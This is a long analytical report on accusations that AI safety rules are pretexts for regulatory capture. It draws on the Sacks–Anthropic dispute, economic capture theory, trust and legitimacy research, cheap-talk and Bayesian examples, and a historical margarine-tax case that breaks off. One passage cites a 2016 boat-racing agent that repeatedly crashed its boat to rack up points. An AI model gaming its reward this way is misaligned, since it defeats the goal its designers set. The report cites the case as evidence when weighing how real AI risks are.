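# Trust in AI safety regulation when the rules are suspected of serving other interests

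## What it means to call a safety rule a pretext

AI safety regulation consists of the laws and official requirements that governments adopt to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, such as duties to test powerful models before release or to publish plans for handling their risks. Opponents of these rules often say that safety is a pretext, meaning a stated reason for a rule that hides its backers' real reason. Some say the hidden aim is to protect leading companies from competition, and others say it is to extend the power of the state. The charge can damage trust whether or not it is true, so this report uses a separate term, "perceived pretext", for the belief that a rule is a pretext.

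On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

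Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just shared an essay (Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). In the essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" and urged the public to force companies like his own to publish what they know about the risks. The quarrel was still going in August 2026, after Sacks had left office (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

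### Four claims in one charge

Sacks's post combines several claims in what reads like a single accusation. "Fear-mongering" is about the danger, "strategy" is about the company's motive, and the damage to startups is about who loses from the rules. "Regulatory capture" is when an industry uses its influence to bend regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

The evidence for or against the claim that the danger is invented is technical, and anyone can examine it without judging Clark's character. He cited the documentation for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, which showed a jump in signs that the model sometimes acts as if it is aware that it is a tool. He also recalled a 2016 experiment in which a program learning a boat-racing game kept crashing its boat and setting it on fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. A sceptic may find this weak evidence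 for talk of catastrophe. They could support that objection with better tests or rival explanations, but Anthropic's revenue has no bearing on it. Even a successful objection would not prove bad faith, since Clark could be sincerely wrong.

People can also tell the truth about a danger for money. To show that a company is doing this, an accuser needs evidence of its conduct, such as internal documents or a record of what it did when safety and revenue conflicted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered some evidence of conduct a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control and gives up significant short-term revenue by doing so. This is the right kind of evidence about motive, but it is weak. The same statement mentions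 a $200 million agreement with the US Department of War, and a company that wants such customers could have commercial reasons for the same refusal. Clark suspected financial motives on the other side, where he saw people spending "tremendous amounts" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool.

Whether a rule favours incumbents, the companies already established in a market, depends on its text and on what it costs businesses of different sizes, not on the motive behind it. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the "Baptists" in a well-known theory of regulation, sincere campaigners whose cause happens to enrich others. Amodei's reply is strongest on whether the rules favour incumbents. California's SB 53, a state law that Anthropic supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company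 with annual gross revenue under $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption threshold, a level of revenue, computing power or capability below which a rule does not apply.

The threshold is good evidence that the law spares small companies, though it is only slight evidence about motive and none about the danger. But a rival would soon lose the exemption if it grew anywhere near as fast as Anthropic, whose annualised revenue, Amodei reports, rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. He also argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. That argument applies only to businesses that build on Claude, and not to a startup that trains a competing model.

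Another common accusation, which Sacks's post does not make, is that a safety rule is a cover for state control. The relevant evidence is what powers a law gives officials and how they use them, especially for purposes unrelated to safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar concern. It presents capture by the regulated companies as only one of the problems with a central AI regulator, since many other special interests could try to sway it, and it observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against their competitors in recent decades. A reader could therefore reject the claim that incumbents use safety rules to hold back competitors and still fear the regulator.

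Proof that the danger is real would not remove that fear, because a government seeking wider powers could use a real emergency at least as well as an imaginary one. Clark said in his talk that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He meant it as a reason to have transparency rules in place beforehand, but someone worried about state power could quote the same line as a warning.

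None of the four claims implies another. A company might sincerely fear a danger that does not exist and back a law that burdens it more than any other company. Or it might exaggerate a real danger to impress customers while supporting a law that does not affect competition. People tend to reason that if somebody gains from a rule, they must have wanted the gain, and so must have made up the danger. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence.

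### Capture in two directions

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for regulatory capture: the policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from the industry's influence on policymakers. A rule that benefits AI companies is therefore not capture if they didn't push for it or if it serves the public well.

This definition doesn't specify whether the rule becomes stricter or weaker. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory in 1971, held that industry generally acquires regulation and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In his model, established companies welcome strict requirements, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues found that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" in this sense, and Sacks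 plainly did. But an industry can also use its influence to weaken rules, prevent their enforcement or stop them from being written.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) study this kind of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They sorted the ways companies influence or evade regulation into 27 mechanisms and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. The count reflects what journalists report (75 of the articles came from Reuters) and was not meant to measure how much capture occurs. The arguments they catalogue are more useful. One of the most frequent justifications for capture was that regulation stifles innovation, which is close to Sacks's complaint about startups, so on their scheme his accusation of capture itself looks rather like a sign of capture.

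Critics on this side make a different pretext charge. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that talk of safety, which governments and corporations dominate, could give exploitative and harmful AI "a veneer of safety". Here the hidden purpose would be to make a product acceptable, whereas Sacks alleged a plan to hold back rivals. A law that only required companies to publish safety plans might draw both complaints, from people who thought only rich companies could bear the burden and from people who thought it restrained nobody. The first group would want the law repealed and the second would want it strengthened, so a finding that the public suspects capture is, by itself, weak evidence of what the public would accept instead.

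Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that would benefit if the accusations were believed. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists some less obvious ways capture can happen: companies know more than officials do, staff move between industry and government, and industry often sets the agenda. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on the philosopher Thomas Metcalf to explain that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies hold the knowledge, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Under these conditions, an official can serve an industry's interests without anyone having intended it, so a rule can result from capture without being a pretext.

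### What the charge does to trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting them to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. It traces trustworthiness to three qualities. Ability is competence in a particular field. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is following principles that person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether actions match words.

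Someone who calls a developer's safety rule a pretext doubts the developer's benevolence and integrity, but not its ability. The accuser attacks benevolence by pointing to a profit motive, and integrity by alleging that the stated reason differs from the real one. A critic who credits Anthropic with a "sophisticated" strategy, for example, does not think it incompetent. Mayer and colleagues held that the three qualities can vary separately and that a perceived lack of any of them can undermine trust. If so, a developer cannot answer the charge with better engineering, because a more rigorous safety test would address doubts about its ability, which the accuser never raised. With regulators, the problem can be ability instead. An agency that depends on companies for its technical knowledge may have honest and well-meaning staff who are unable to notice when the companies mislead them.

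Mayer and colleagues also drew on persuasion research done at Yale in the 1950s, according to which speakers seem less trustworthy when they have something to gain by lying. By that standard, an AI company seems less trustworthy whether it warns about AI or says there is nothing to worry about.

By design, the model covers only trust between two specific parties in an organisation, such as an employee and a manager, not trust in people at large. Institutional trust, the willingness to rely on an organisation because of beliefs about its competence, goodwill and honesty, extends the idea to bodies that most people never deal with. In the model, people learn about benevolence through dealings over time, and until then they rely on integrity, which they can judge from what others report. Most citizens never get past that early stage with a regulator or an AI company. If the model also applies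 to institutions, a visible mismatch between an institution's words and its deeds should do unusual harm to trust in it.

### The right to decide

A person can distrust a regulator and still think it has the right to decide, just as someone who loses in court may think poorly of the judge but accept the ruling. The German sociologist Max Weber held that a system of authority rests on people's faith in it, which may come from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in legality (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, similarly describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is "appropriate, proper, and just", and so to feel that they ought to defer to it. Legitimacy in this sense is the belief of those under an authority that it has the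 right to decide, and researchers can measure it by asking them.

In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy were only belief, the powerful could manufacture it with good publicity, and we would have to conclude that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. He proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that people's beliefs would justify it. An investigator can check from the public record whether the power conforms to established rules, whether beliefs shared by rulers and ruled support those rules, and whether the ruled have shown their consent, for instance by voting or making an agreement.

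A charge of pretext bears mainly on the question about shared beliefs, because Beetham held that an arrangement must serve a recognisably general interest, not just the interests of the powerful. A self-serving safety law would lack this support even if the legislature followed proper procedure and companies publicly endorsed the law. Beetham argued that the legitimacy of the British electoral system weakened as its results diverged from the votes cast, before the public acknowledged the problem. By the same reasoning, a safety law that served only its backers would have weak legitimacy even before anyone became suspicious, whereas for Weber its legitimacy would weaken only once people suspected it.

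Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, brings these ideas to AI and separates legitimacy from performance: even a perfectly benevolent system could meet a full-blown legitimacy crisis if people did not recognise anyone's right to set its rules. (Abiri credits Beetham with defining legitimacy as widespread belief, which is the definition Beetham was attacking.)

People can believe an authority is legitimate when it isn't. Beetham measured power against a society's own beliefs, whereas many philosophers ask whether an authority actually has the right to rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains, proposed a test. An authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. An AI developer already has reason not to cause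 a disaster, so by this test a regulator has rightful authority over it if the developer would avoid disasters more reliably by obeying the regulator than by judging for itself.

Motives do not matter under this test. A rule could pass even if a company lobbied for it out of greed, and a rule against an imaginary danger would fail even if honest people wrote it. Other philosophers consider how a state imposes its rules, so they could count deceit in a rule's making against it even if the rule worked.

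### Fear, advantage and obligation

Obedience alone is weak evidence that a rule is legitimate. A developer that publishes a safety plan required by law may do so because it fears the penalty. It may expect to gain, because customers like to see such plans or because the work is a greater burden for a rival. Or it may accept that lawmakers have the right to require the plan, even if it thinks this particular requirement is foolish. Beetham called fear and advantage prudential reasons and contrasted them with obligation, which is a moral reason. Mayer and colleagues also observed that people cooperate without trust when somebody will punish cheating, or when the other side's motives happen to suit them. A company that had captured a rule should therefore comply with it readily, because the rule would serve its interests.

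People's reasons for complying with a rule affect what they do when circumstances change. Compliance from fear lasts as long as the enforcement does. Beetham wrote that once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer intervene, the end of the communist governments in Eastern Europe was only a matter of time. Compliance for advantage should stop when the rule's disadvantages begin to outweigh its benefits. Weber thought that an order resting on belief in its legitimacy was more stable than one resting on self-interest or habit. Such an order also takes less effort to maintain. Beetham compared a ruler without legitimacy to a teacher whose pupils see no value in education, and who uses the energy meant for teaching to keep order. Tyler's work ties the sense of obligation to procedural justice, which means that decision-makers hear people out, stay neutral, show respect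 and give reasons.

In practice the reasons mix, and Beetham conceded that it can be hard to tell which matters most in a given case. He added that public acts of consent create a commitment even when people perform them out of self-interest. On that view, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 helps bind it to the law, even if Sacks was right about why the company endorsed it.

Economic theory can identify who stands to gain from a rule, but not why a particular person supports it. Researchers can use historical cases and the record of AI disputes since 2023 to compare what a rule's backers said with what they did. Surveys and interviews measure whether people believe a rule is a pretext, and those beliefs may be far from the truth about anyone's motives. To find out whether suspicion itself lowers trust or support, researchers need controlled experiments that vary the suspected motive while keeping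 the rule the same. Studies of compliance come closest to real behaviour, but researchers usually have to infer the reasons for it.

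## Theory: who gains from a safety rule, and what an interested warning proves

Economists have long known that companies, which usually complain about regulation, sometimes ask for it. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) starts from the state's power to coerce people lawfully, which companies lack. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to profit from this coercion. He expected it to ask for a cash subsidy, control over who may enter the market, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) or fixed prices.

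A cash subsidy attracts new companies, which then take a share of it. If the state keeps newcomers out instead, the companies already in the market keep the whole gain. Stigler used this to explain why the American oil industry had sought quotas on imported oil rather than cash. The quotas cost the public at least $5 billion a year, while he estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. He predicted that every industry with the power to control entry would seek to do so, and that regulation would often slow the growth of new firms as well.

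Stigler argues that voters allow this because finding out about such a policy is a greater burden to them than the policy itself. An oil quota adds a little to each household's bills but can earn the oil companies a fortune. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten determined opponents at the next election, and cannot win with the support of people who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards.

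The leading AI developers seem well placed to have this kind of influence, because they are few and rich, and most voters know little about the details of AI law. But the same advantages would help them if they wanted no rules at all, so we can't tell from their political strength which outcome they want.

Nor did Stigler think that the largest companies always get their way. When the US government first handed out its oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Small companies have more weight in politics than they have in the market. An exemption for small AI companies would therefore be quite compatible with his theory. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers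 have identified it with the idea ever since.)

Stigler's account leaves out people who want a rule for its stated reason. Bruce Yandle, an American economist, joined the government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. To his surprise, some people in the affected industries feared that he would get rid of costly rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Yandle thought such alliances did best where the public already had a serious worry and the "solution" to it happened to move money towards a particular group.

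The same law can thus have both sincere and self-interested backers, and the charge of pretext may apply only to the bootlegger. The bootlegger doesn't need to lie, because the Baptist will make the moral case anyway. For the same reason, a company's silence about an AI bill is poor evidence that it has nothing to gain.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle himself called the theory "crude", although other scholars had by then applied it to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. That range is also a reason for caution, because almost any rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a bootlegger will probably find one.

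### When a costly rule is worth having

The Sunday closing law places no burden on Yandle's bootlegger, but an AI company that supports a safety rule usually has to obey it too, and it is not obvious how the company could profit from that.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways a company can harm a competitor. It can cut its prices until the competitor gives up, but then it loses money at once in the hope of making it back later. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor soon produces less, and the company can immediately charge more or sell more, even if the competitor stays in business. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing. Yandle gives the early example of the London weavers, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in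 the realm to have the dimensions of London cloth.

Their model has one dominant company, which sets the price, and a fringe of small rivals, which accept it. The dominant company is sure to gain if the rule pushes up the market price by more than it pushes up the company's own average cost. This happens when:

rise in its average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost × 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × s))

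Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and m is the dominant company's share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by d percent and rivals increase their output by s percent. If d and s are both 1 and the dominant company has half the market, the fraction is a third. The company then profits from any rule that raises its average cost by less than a third of the rise in its rivals' marginal cost. If it has 80% of the market, the fraction is only a sixth, because the rivals are so small that their higher costs hardly raise the price.

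The formula applies to costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory dealt with these variable costs. But much of the cost of an AI safety rule is probably fixed, since testing a model or writing a safety plan takes about as much work for a thousand customers as for a million. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to produce, so a rival that can afford it has no reason to produce less. A fixed cost helps the dominant company mainly by making rivals leave the market or stay out of it.

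Suppose a rule costs every company in a market $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for Company A, which has annual revenue of $10 billion, and 20% for Company B, which has $50 million. B has to close unless it was making at least $10 million in profit or has investors who will cover the loss. If all its customers then move to A, and A earns a 40% margin on the extra $50 million of sales, A gains $20 million a year. After paying its own $10 million for compliance, A is $10 million a year better off than without the rule.

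That outcome depends on B closing and on where its customers go. If only half of them choose A, A breaks even. If B finds the money and survives, or if the law exempts B, A loses $10 million.

Even in the best case, A gains only a thousandth of its revenue, which is a weak motive for inventing a catastrophe. The motive is stronger if there are many companies like B. With twenty of them, A would still pay $10 million but could collect $400 million. The motive is also stronger if A expects a particular small rival to become a large one. But these figures are invented, and theory can't supply real ones. Getting them requires finding out what compliance costs, which companies would close because of it, and who would gain their customers.

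An exemption solves B's problem only while B stays small. Suppose a law fully exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, and compliance still costs $10 million. (California's SB 53 exempts companies under that line from publishing a safety framework, but those that develop the most capable models must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.) A company just below the line with a 10% profit margin makes about $50 million a year. Crossing the line would cost it a fifth of that profit, and it would need revenue of $600 million to earn as much as before. Some companies might limit their growth for that reason, which would fit Stigler's prediction about the growth of new firms. Still, the rule would cost a company at the line 2% of its revenue, compared with 20% for B, and a company that doubles in size every year would grow from $500 million to $600 million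 in a few months. A threshold set in computing power could instead catch a startup that trains a very large model before it has any revenue.

Exempting companies below a revenue threshold does not solve the problem that some safety rules pose for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Suppose a rule requires developers to watch for misuse of their models and cut off the people responsible. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this at some expense, but a developer that has published the parameters cannot, because the model is running on other people's machines. A large open-weight developer would not qualify for a small-company exemption. The exemption may not even protect small companies that build their products on a large developer's open model, if that developer stops releasing new versions.

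To a suspicious competitor, a restriction on publishing AI models looks just like the product standard Salop and Scheffman describe, which shuts out rivals at little cost to its backer. But nobody can recall a model once it is published, which is a good reason to worry about publishing a dangerous one. An honest regulator could therefore write the same restriction as a company scheming to exclude its rivals.

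### What would count as proof of capture

In a supplementary note of 1975, Stigler wrote that researchers should deduce the "truly intended effects" of a policy from its actual effects. By this reasoning, if a policy makes company A $10 million richer, someone intended that result.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think a generation of economists adopted this rule far too readily. One of their examples is an American limit on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it, and presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit might have lasted because of inertia, American institutions that make any policy hard to change, or public support. They also cite the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes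 income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find them.

Carpenter and Moss's own standard for alleging capture has three parts. The accuser should first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser should show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive does not satisfy this last part.

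In the case of companies A and B, A's $10 million gain meets none of these requirements. An accuser would first have to argue that the rule serves the public badly, for instance because its costs outweigh the harm it prevents. They might then find that an early draft exempted companies like B, and that a later draft dropped the exemption after A's lobbyists asked for the change. They would then have a strong case, and A's gain would help explain why it lobbied.

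This standard is more demanding than the definition from Wei and colleagues because it requires intent. Carpenter and Moss accept that officials absorbing an industry's outlook without noticing is a possible form of capture, but only if the companies deliberately set out to change how officials think. They admit that this requirement may lead researchers to miss real cases, but they consider false diagnoses of capture the more common mistake at present. That trade-off is reasonable for a scholar with access to archives, but a citizen deciding whether to support a bill next month can seldom meet the standard and has to settle for a tentative opinion.

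Even an apparent confession may prove less than it seems to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the act that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would side with the railroads more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records one interested man's prediction, not what the commission went on to do. The letter is much better evidence of motive, because it gives a private reason for keeping the law that no railroad would have offered in public.

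Large companies can benefit from regulation even when nobody has influenced the regulator. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) mathematically models a regulator that approves new products, with drug approval in mind, and assumes that companies have no political influence over it. The regulator cares about its reputation for protecting the public, and an approval is hard to take back. It therefore keeps reviewing a product until the benefit of approving it outweighs both the risk to its reputation and the value of learning more. The regulator has less to learn about a company that submits many products, so it tends to approve that company's products sooner, even if the company's safety record is worse than average. The first companies to offer a treatment for a disease also get quicker decisions, because organised patients press for them. Any remaining delay does less damage to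 a large company than to a startup, which may run out of money while it waits.

If a government began to license AI models, established developers could therefore expect faster decisions than newcomers even from incorruptible officials. The theoretical model applies less to a law that only requires companies to publish a safety plan, since nobody has to wait for permission.

A rule can also favour large companies and still be a good one. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, argues that regulations that on balance improve health or safety may still weaken competition. One of his examples is the requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford much more easily than small ones. Another is the American banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to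 leave the business.

Capture comes in degrees, so proving it is not enough to justify repealing a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests have reduced a rule's benefit but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced it. For example, a safety law might have prevented $100 million of harm a year at a cost of $30 million. If lobbying weakens it so that it prevents only $60 million of harm at the same cost, companies have partly captured the law, but repealing it would still cost the public $30 million a year.

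The lobbying in that example weakens the law, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They believe it accounts for most of the alarm about capture in recent decades. The 17 AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were likewise worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided rules. The same standard of proof applies whether a company supports or opposes a safety law. A company that opposes one stands to save money, but that alone does not show that it is hiding its real reasons.

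### What a warning is worth

Most people will never see the lobbying records. They hear a company say that AI is dangerous, and they know that the company may profit if they believe it.

People often become less confident in one explanation for an event when they learn of another that could account for it. Psychologists call this causal discounting, an idea Harold Kelley developed as part of the attribution theory he summarised in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973). Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, illustrate it with a man who buys an automatic sprinkler and finds his lawn wet the next morning. He concludes that the sprinkler worked, but becomes less sure when he reads that it rained overnight. The rain didn't stop the sprinkler from running, but it could have wet the grass by itself. People can discount a company's warning in the same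 way, because either real danger or the hope of profit could have prompted it.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish two ways the man might respond. If his confidence that the sprinkler had been on returns to what it was before he saw the lawn, he is explaining away. They reserve the word "discounting" for a larger drop, to below that level. Someone who explains away a warning about AI returns to their earlier view of the danger, while someone who discounts it comes to think AI is safer than they did before, because a company with something to gain called it dangerous.

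Economists approach the same problem from the speaker's side. They call communication "cheap talk" when saying one thing costs the speaker no more than saying another. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Under further assumptions, communication can become more informative as their interests get closer.

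A small example shows why precise warnings fail. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be at any level between 0 and 1. The public wants precautions that match the danger exactly. The company wants them 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would hold back its rivals, and it dislikes falling short of that level as much as exceeding it. If the public believed the company's figures, the company would always add 0.1, and the public would learn to ignore them.

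The company can still be believed if it sends one of only two messages, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The public assumes the danger is in the middle of the reported range, so it sets precautions at 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the company would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers to say "below" when the danger is lower and "above" when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. But it cannot credibly be more precise. If it wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the public's ideal, even these two messages would not be credible.

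At the extreme, a company wants the strictest possible rules whatever the facts are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that how much a sender can reveal depends largely on how its preferences relate to the receiver's. The sender can reveal everything if both want the same thing, but its messages carry no information if one's gain is always the other's loss. Such a company's warning would also tell the public nothing, because it would give the same warning in every case.

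### The same warning in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger from AI is real. She believes a company would be 90% likely to warn about it if it were real and 60% likely if it were not, since warnings bring publicity and perhaps laws that help the company. The company then issues a warning.

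Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 200, and the company warns in 180 of those. It also warns in 480 of the other 800. Only 180 of the 660 warnings are true, so after hearing one she should put the chance of danger at about 27%. That is only a little higher than the 20% she started with, because the company would probably have warned her even if there were no danger.

Suppose instead that the company supports a rule that will hurt its own business. She thinks it would do so half the time if the danger were real, and only 5% of the time if it were not. That gives 100 cases of support among the 200 real dangers and 40 among the 800 false ones. The danger is real in 100 of those 140 cases, so her estimate rises to about 71%. Economists call such an act a costly signal, meaning one that an insincere speaker would find too expensive to imitate. She finds it persuasive because the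 company is ten times as likely to support the rule if the danger is real, even though it supports the rule less often than it issues warnings.

Suppose an accuser convinces her that the company would warn 90% of the time whether or not there was any danger. She should then expect 180 true warnings and 720 false ones, so her estimate stays at 20%. If she fully believes the accuser, the warning is no evidence of danger, but she also has no reason to think AI is safer than she did before. If she is half convinced, and thinks the company she first imagined and the one the accuser describes are equally likely, her estimate is 23%.

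A warning would bring her estimate below 20% only if she believed that the company warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. This is possible, since a company with a dangerous product might keep quiet about it, while one with a harmless product might boast that it is dangerously powerful. If she put the probability of a warning at 0.6 with a real danger and 0.9 without one, a warning would reduce her estimate to 14%. But she would need evidence that the company behaves this way, and the fact that it profits from warnings does not by itself support that theory.

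Suspicion also affects what she can learn from a company's silence. The company she first imagined stays quiet in 20 of the 200 dangerous situations and 320 of the 800 safe ones, so its silence would lower her estimate of danger from 20% to 6%. If she thinks the company's statements have nothing to do with the facts, she can learn nothing from either its silence or its warnings. An accuser who persuades the public to ignore a company's warnings therefore also gives people reason to ignore its reassurances.

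The costly signal has a weakness too, because it depends on the listener agreeing that the rule is costly. In the earlier example, Company A lost $10 million a year under a rule that exempted B, and gained $10 million under a rule that drove B out of business. If A supports the rule without the exemption, a suspicious listener will say that it stands to profit. She might put the chance of its support at 0.4 even if there were no danger, and her estimate of the chance of danger would then rise only to 24%, instead of 71%. An exemption for small rivals therefore protects them and also makes the large company's support more believable, because it removes one way for the company to profit.

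A company may still have a selfish reason to support a safety rule that costs it money. A company with revenue of $10 billion might gladly spend $10 million on compliance to gain a reputation as the responsible developer, even if it did not believe in the danger. For its support to show sincerity, the cost must be high enough to deter a company that does not believe in the danger. Outsiders can estimate the cost of compliance, but it is much harder to know how much a company values its reputation or the goodwill of officials.

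Speaking falsely can also be risky if the law punishes false statements or investigators are likely to expose them. A developer that publishes results from tests others can repeat takes a risk that it doesn't take when it says it is afraid. If others do repeat the tests, the listener can judge the danger from the results and no longer has to rely on the developer's sincerity.

### Whether people reason like this

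Bayes' rule shows how a listener should revise her beliefs if she has settled on all the probabilities, but not where real people get those probabilities or whether they revise their beliefs this way. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a long disagreement among psychologists about this. Some hold that people discount too little and others that they discount too much, and experiments have found both explaining away and the larger drop.

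Some of the evidence for discounting may result from how researchers asked the question. Many studies used a single scale with the person's character at one end and the situation at the other, so people could not give more weight to one cause without giving less to the other. In a 1998 review, the psychologist John McClure argued that this design produces discounting artificially and that many of the effects disappear without it. A survey that asked whether AI companies talk about danger because they believe in it or because they profit from it would have the same fault, since respondents who thought both were true could not say so.

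How much a listener should discount a warning also depends on whether the two causes tend to occur together. Rain and an automatic sprinkler are unrelated, but a company's knowledge of danger and its chance of profit may well be connected, because the developers with the most capable models are likely both to see new risks first and to have the strongest market position to protect. If so, learning that a company stands to profit should reduce a listener's belief in the danger by less than if the two were unrelated. How many people make this adjustment is an empirical question.

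Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) survey the many laboratory games in which economists have tested cheap talk. The experimenter sets the payoffs in these games and can tell the players exactly how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. Members of the public who hear an AI company's warning have to guess how far its interests differ from theirs, often with help from the company's competitors, who also have their own interests.

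## Historical cases: safety rules that helped established producers

Someone who hears a company's warning today has to guess how real the danger is and what the company wants. Older rules require less guesswork, because scientists have had longer to study the danger, the market has had time to respond, and lawsuits have sometimes forced companies to release internal documents. Good records survive for four rules that established producers supported or helped to shape: the American taxes on margarine, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, the toy-testing law of 2008 and the tobacco law of 2009.

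### Margarine, 1886 to 1950

Margarine, then called oleomargarine, reached American shops in the 1870s as a cheap substitute for butter. Its makers coloured it yellow, and dairy farmers complained that sellers were passing it off as butter. *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine* (Dewees, 1939) quotes a moderate version of the complaint, written in 1877 by Eastburn Reeder, a butter maker on Pennsylvania's board of agriculture. Reeder wrote that if the factories could make something better than butter they should charge more for it, but they must not sell it as butter.

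Dairymen also attacked margarine's purity. In 1882 they formed the National Association for the Prevention of Adulteration of Butter, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. By the mid-1880s, 17 states regulated margarine and seven banned it, and the dairymen wanted a federal law as well.

Senator Warner Miller of New York, who sponsored the 1886 federal bill to tax margarine, told the Senate "I resort to no subterfuges". The Senate Finance Committee's *Repealing the Taxes on Oleomargarine* (1949) recounts that he wanted the tax to give the government control of the industry, rather than to raise revenue, so that nobody would buy margarine without knowing it. Trade unions in Pittsburgh passed resolutions, printed in the Congressional Record that year, that called margarine a clean and healthy food and complained that the only reason anyone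 gave for taxing it was that it competed with butter.

The act taxed margarine at 2 cents a pound and charged annual fees of $600 to manufacturers, $480 to wholesalers and $48 to shops. It also required labelled packages and directed the tax authorities to appoint a chemist and a microscopist to help police the trade (Lee 2015, *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine*). In 1902 Congress cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent a pound and raised the tax on artificially coloured yellow margarine to 10 cents. A congressional committee argued in *Oleomargarine and Other Imitation Dairy Products* that if margarine was as wholesome as its makers claimed, people would buy it in its natural colour. Dairies could still colour their own butter when it came out pale. A few states had required margarine makers to dye their product pink, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1898 that this amounted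 to a ban.

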